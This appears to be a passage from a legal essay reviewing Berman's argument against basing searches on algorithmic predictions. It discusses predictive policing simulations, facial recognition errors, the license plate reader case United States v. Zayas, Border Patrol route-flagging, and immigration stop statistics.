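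More recent work suggests that this problem also arises without machine learning. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It compared PredPol's formula with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes cluster, under eight combinations of staffing, data and crime type. Both methods produced feedback loops. On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest racial gap in police presence. But its bias tended to grow faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

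The direction of the bias also varied. PredPol shifted police toward Black neighborhoods when the simulation used records of aggravated assault, but mostly toward White ones when it included all crimes. The study treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so it can't show how biased the records were. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece examined that problem in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (2026) by deleting some of Chicago's crime records and running a prediction model on the rest. When they deleted records from areas where one ethnic group was the majority, the model usually missed more of the crime affecting that group. A community where crimes go unrecorded may therefore get too little police protection rather than too much police attention.

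These simulations leave out the possibility that patrols prevent crime. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to its predictions, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept generating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra police attention. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. But racial disparities in arrests grew, both for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. Where patrols deter crime, the new records push the next prediction down. Berman's concern fits her own example, drug crime, better than it fits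 burglary, because the police mostly find drug crime by looking for it.

All of these studies concern where to send patrols, while Berman's thesis is about whom the police may search. But a model that flagged cars would have a similar problem. Police who searched only flagged cars would learn how often a flag was right, but never how many cars the model should have flagged and didn't. Each search would also add to their records of the kinds of car they already suspected.

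### A human in the loop

Berman discusses one popular safeguard, a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's output. She cites Andrew Guthrie Ferguson and another legal scholar, Ric Simmons, as supporters, but rejects the idea in a single paragraph. She doesn't propose a set of safeguards, list conditions under which the police could use a model, or say how anyone should test one.

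Her first objection is that a prediction is no easier for the person searched to understand after a judge or officer confirms it. This is right if the human only approves the output, but less persuasive if the officer has to give their own reasons, because the person searched can then dispute them.

Berman also argues that people will usually defer to a model unless they have conclusive evidence that it is wrong, because its output looks like a precise scientific calculation. She cites no study for this, but the wolf experiment offers some support. Ten of the 27 students trusted a bad model even though they had training in the subject and had just seen it make two mistakes in ten. Most of those ten stopped trusting it once they saw what it relied on, which suggests that showing people the basis for a prediction could help. But the study was small, and being asked the same questions twice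 may have made the students suspicious. A police officer at the roadside would also have less time and probably less training.

### Can a prediction be one factor among others?

In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, Michael Rich (2016) gives predictions a more modest role, as one factor among others when an officer decides whether she has enough suspicion. He observes that these algorithms decide when established facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, which only humans used to do. He finds existing doctrine inadequate for this and proposes checks outside the courts to ensure that the algorithms are accurate and effective.

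Berman is closer to these scholars than her paragraph on the human in the loop suggests. In an early footnote, she says Ferguson, Rich and Simmons reached a conclusion similar to hers about predictive algorithms. She objects there that they treat the problem as one about machine learning, when it is really the old debate over statistical evidence.

The weaker version of Berman's thesis is compatible with Rich's approach, because it rules out only relying on a prediction alone. Suppose the model flags a car and the driver then gives a confused account of where he has been. The officer can cite that account in court, and the driver can contest it. But Berman also writes that "any use of the probabilistic output of computer models" will share the flaws of relying on accuracy and magnify them. Some of her reasons apply even when the prediction is only part of the basis for suspicion. If the driver's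 account would not have been enough without the flag, the suspicion depends on the flag, which he still can't challenge. Berman doesn't say how much an unexplained prediction may contribute before this becomes a problem.

To treat a prediction as one factor, the officer also has to know what the prediction relied on. If the model flagged the car because of a recent trip to Miami, and she cites the same trip as a separate reason for suspicion, she counts one fact twice and makes the case for a search look stronger than it is.

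## What have scholars, police and courts made of the question since 2020?

Berman's article does not seem to have received a published review or a reply devoted to it, and its influence on later work is unclear. But police now use computers to pick out suspects in ways close to her hypothetical, and two later scholars have proposed their own limits.

### Corroboration

Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, writes about searches that start with a known crime and an unknown culprit. Police can ask a company such as Google which phones were near the scene at the time (a geofence) or who searched for certain terms (a keyword warrant). After a 2020 arson killed five people in Denver, police solved the case by finding out who had looked up the address of the house. Police can also use facial recognition software to compare a picture of the culprit with a large collection of photos. Fan proposes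 that none of these results should be enough for an arrest without corroboration, meaning other evidence that points to the same person.

She worries mainly about mistakes. Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., a 61-year-old man, alleges in a lawsuit that he was in California when two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut in Houston. The company's facial recognition software matched him to one of the robbers, and the police arrested him. He alleges that three inmates beat and sexually assaulted him in jail before his lawyer showed where he had been during the robbery.

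The store's manager also picked out Murphy's photo, which gave the police a second piece of evidence. But the manager had first dealt with the company's loss prevention staff, who already knew about the match. Fan would therefore refuse to count corroboration that the match has tainted. Her other example is *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York case about stolen packages. Police policy barred detectives from treating a facial recognition match as probable cause. So a detective compared the security footage with the matched man's mug shot and tattoos and attested that he recognized him, in effect counting one piece of evidence twice. Fan calls this a "farcical end-run" around the policy.

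At least one federal appeals court has reasoned this way. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), sensors that listen for gunfire reported two shots in Peoria, Illinois, at 4:40 a.m. An officer stopped the only car he saw leaving the area and found a gun under a passenger's seat. The court agreed that an alert "standing on its own" should not let the police stop a nearby car without individualized suspicion of that car. But it upheld the stop because 911 callers had also reported shots and fleeing suspects, and because this was the only car on the only street leading away.

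Fan doesn't think police policies are enough. Detectives in Hennepin County, Minnesota, arrested Kylese Perryman for a series of robberies after facial recognition software misidentified him, although the county's training manual required them to verify a match independently. A judge dismissed his civil rights claim against the county because a county is liable only for violations that its own policy or custom causes, and the detectives had broken the county's policy.

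Fan would rather rely on the law of evidence than on the Fourth Amendment, which she thinks has become too focused on privacy. Trial judges can hold hearings on whether a technology works and order disclosure of how it works. A federal judge in New York did this with a DNA analysis program and later let the public see its source code. The Supreme Court, by contrast, accepts only about one percent of the petitions it receives.

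Evidence hearings do little for people who plead guilty. Fan describes a case in which a man stole a package of socks and threatened a store employee with a box cutter. The police texted the employee a photo that facial recognition software had produced and asked, "Is this the guy?" Defense lawyers requested information about the software, and prosecutors resisted, citing trade secrets. Prosecutors then offered to reduce the felony charges to a misdemeanor, and the dispute ended without any disclosure.

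Fan's rule resembles the weaker version of Berman's thesis, under which a prediction can be used but isn't enough by itself, though their reasons differ. Fan wants corroboration because these tools make errors at unknown rates, so her argument would weaken if a tool proved extremely accurate, while Berman's would not. Fan's rule is also about arrests, so it may not protect the driver in Berman's hypothetical, whose trunk the officer searched.

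In *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, Sinha (2024) studied state and federal court opinions and concluded that Fourth Amendment law does not require judges to examine the reliability of technology said to predict or detect crime. Judges are used to deferring to officers about suspicion, and officers increasingly leave that judgment to a machine. She proposes that courts consider reliability when deciding whether a search or seizure was reasonable. If she is right, courts are not enforcing even the uncontroversial half of Berman's thesis, that a prediction has to be accurate. Sinha also recommends policy changes for searches that never lead to a prosecution, because a judge may never review them.

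### United States v. Zayas

The real case closest to Berman's hypothetical comes from Westchester County, New York. In March 2022 the police there stopped David Zayas's gray Chevrolet and found drugs, a gun and cash. They were watching for the car because a software search of 1.6 billion license plate records had picked it out. *Forbes* reported in 2023 that prosecutors described nine trips from Massachusetts to New York, with routes and short stays they considered typical of drug trafficking.

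The records came from license plate readers, cameras that record each passing plate, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Gold and Thaxter (2023), in *David Zayas's Motion to Suppress All Evidence*, describe how the police used them. The county had 480 cameras, which scanned about 16.2 million plates a week, and it kept the records for two years. Police usually search such records to find a stolen car, see who passed a crime scene, or trace someone they already suspect. Here, officers had no suspect and no particular crime, and they searched the whole database for driving patterns they considered "consistent with interstate narcotics trafficking".

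The motion describes a weaker pattern than the prosecutors did. According to the motion, the police singled out two trips and noted nothing specific that made the others suspicious. On October 16, 2020, cameras recorded Zayas driving south through Scarsdale at 12:44 p.m. and north through Yonkers at 3:31 p.m. On August 21, 2021, they recorded him in Rye at 8:17 a.m. and in Yonkers at 9:10 a.m. The police then set an alert for his plate. When a camera next detected it, an officer followed the car and pulled it over. The police questioned Zayas and had a dog sniff the car.

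Gold and Thaxter argued that searching the database was an unconstitutional search. They relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to obtain seven days or more of a person's cell phone location records. They accepted that drivers may have no right to privacy in a single sighting of their plates. But the police had searched two years of records, compared with 127 days in *Carpenter*, and each record placed the car within feet of a known point. They argued that the court should therefore exclude everything the police found as a result of the search.

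This was a serious argument, but plate records are much sparser than phone records. A phone creates location records wherever its owner takes it, while these cameras recorded Zayas only when he drove past one. The government relied on 21 data points. Gold and Thaxter replied that surveillance can violate privacy even when it has gaps, as an appeals court had held about a surveillance program in Baltimore.

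They also claimed that the police had searched the locations of "hundreds of millions of people", which is hard to believe of one county. They compared the number of scans with traffic counts and found that the cameras recorded about 11 percent of passing vehicles. They then treated 11 percent of the 1.6 billion scans as different vehicles. But that percentage doesn't show how many different vehicles were scanned, and the same commuter could appear in the database hundreds of times.

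Fan writes that appeals courts disagreed in 2024 about whether the Fourth Amendment protects even a short period of phone location data. One of the cases, *United States v. Chatrie*, involved a geofence. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* argues that the principles recognized in *Chatrie* should also apply to license plate readers, because the Constitution requires "a particular reason to search a particular person".

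If searching the database required a warrant, the court should exclude the evidence, however well the pattern of Zayas's trips predicted drug trafficking. If no warrant was required, the court would still have to decide whether the pattern was suspicious enough to justify what the police did next. *Forbes* reported that Zayas pleaded guilty to a drug trafficking charge, and there seems to be no published ruling on either question in his case.

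### Would Berman's test exclude the trips?

Berman's distinction between what people are and what they have done does not exclude Zayas's trips, because they were things he did. For the same reason, a court could not dismiss the pattern as a mere statistic about people from Massachusetts.

Berman also requires the police to be able to answer the question "why this individual rather than any other?" Whether the trips justify singling out one driver depends on how many other people make similar ones. A divorced father might bring his daughter to her mother in the Bronx every month and drive straight home, or a patient might see a specialist in Manhattan and return the same day. To judge the pattern, a court would want to know how many cars the search flagged and how many of those contained drugs. The defense did not even have the exact terms of the search.

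Parts of Berman's article suggest that she would reject the pattern outright. She lists past actions, such as a criminal history, alongside age and race as factors that algorithms rely on. She objects that a person may have no connection to anything inherently suspicious, so that "someone is suspicious only because the model said they were". Driving to Yonkers is not inherently suspicious, but neither is her own example of grounds for suspicion, paying cash for a plane ticket and checking no luggage. She can't consistently accept suspicion of the airline passenger and reject suspicion of the driver just because each of his trips was innocent.

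It makes more sense to ask, following Berman's argument about explanation, whether drug trafficking explains the trips much better than the innocent alternatives do. Two short visits ten months apart need hardly any explanation. Nine visits along the same few routes, each lasting only an hour or two, would be odder and might reasonably add to an officer's suspicion. But even these would probably not provide probable cause to search a car without other evidence.

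The Supreme Court has treated a driver's route as one fact among several. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a Border Patrol agent in Arizona stopped a minivan on a back road that smugglers used, around the time agents changed shifts. The driver had slowed sharply when he saw the agent and sat stiffly at the wheel, and the children in the back waved mechanically. The Court unanimously upheld the stop. Because the agent had watched the driver and the children himself, the Court did not have to decide whether a pattern in a database would be enough on its own.

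Berman's concern about opacity also applies to *Zayas*, though not for the reason she emphasizes. According to the motion, officers were looking for patterns they themselves considered suspicious, so they could have explained what they were looking for. The defense asked for any report identifying the car. The government said the police kept no separate report of that kind, but the software company's website said the system stored such reports automatically. Ordinary disclosure rules could solve this problem.

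### Stops that hide the prediction

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was running a similar program on a much larger scale, including on roads far from the border. Cameras record license plates, and an algorithm flags cars as suspicious based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Agents may then pass the information to local police, who pull the driver over for something minor, such as speeding, failing to signal or hanging an air freshener from the mirror. Drivers may never learn that they were stopped because of their route.

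Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes the Border Patrol, defended the program. It said it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies, federal law and the Constitution govern their use. It declined to give operational details, citing national security.

One of the drivers in the investigation was Alek Schott of Houston, who had made an overnight trip toward the Mexican border for work. A sheriff's deputy near San Antonio stopped his truck in 2022, saying he had drifted over a lane line. Officers searched the truck and found nothing. The stop would have looked like ordinary traffic enforcement if Schott had not sued. His lawsuit helped reveal how local deputies and federal agents share information about drivers.

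Under *Whren*, the traffic violation allows a court to uphold the stop without asking about the officer's real motive, and so without asking about the algorithm. But in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the police may not prolong a traffic stop for a dog sniff unless they have reasonable suspicion of some other crime. The prediction could then help supply that suspicion. In *Zayas*, according to the motion, the government used the plate records to help justify both the stop and its extension, so a judge could have examined those records.

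But officers can often avoid relying on the prediction. The driver may consent to a search, or the dog may arrive before the officer finishes writing the ticket. The officer may also be able to cite the driver's nervousness instead. If the dog then alerts, the police will usually have probable cause. The court then reviews a traffic violation, a nervous driver and a dog's alert, which are all kinds of evidence it knows how to assess.

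This is a problem for Berman's confidence in ordinary court procedure. She worries about errors that nobody can challenge, such as a decision to deny a foreigner entry to the country, but thinks most searches are different because the defendant knows about the search and can contest it in court. Drivers stopped this way know about the search but not the prediction, so they don't know what to contest. Her rule against relying on a prediction alone would not help them much either, since the police officially relied on something else. Civil suits, like Schott's and one that Westchester County has faced since June 2026, may be a better way to bring such programs before a judge, because they don't depend on the police having found anything.

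### Group statistics in immigration stops

While some police forces were using detailed records of individual drivers, the federal government was defending stops based on much cruder generalizations. In July 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people based only on one or more of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and type of work. In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (September 2025), the Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued, and the majority gave no reasons.

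Justice Brett Kavanaugh, explaining his own vote, wrote that about 10 percent of the people in the Los Angeles area were in the country illegally. He added that many of them gather in certain places to look for work, take jobs in fields such as landscaping and construction, come from Mexico or Central America, and speak little English. He accepted that ethnicity alone cannot create reasonable suspicion but thought it could count along with the other factors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, objected in dissent that the four factors describe a great many people who have done nothing wrong.

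Most of these factors are what Berman calls facts about what a person is. Going to a car wash or working as a landscaper is conduct in a sense, but it hardly distinguishes one worker from another. On her account, agents who know only these things about a man have no individualized suspicion of him.

Kavanaugh's reasoning should also dissatisfy someone who cares only about accuracy. The 10 percent figure is a base rate for the whole region, but an agent needs to know what share of the people who fit all four factors are in the country illegally. That share can't be inferred from the fact that many people who are there illegally work in landscaping, because a large majority of Spanish-speaking landscapers could still be citizens or legal residents. The decision does not establish that group statistics of this kind are enough to justify a stop, since Kavanaugh wrote only for himself and the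 Court was deciding whether to suspend an order, not whether the stops were lawful.
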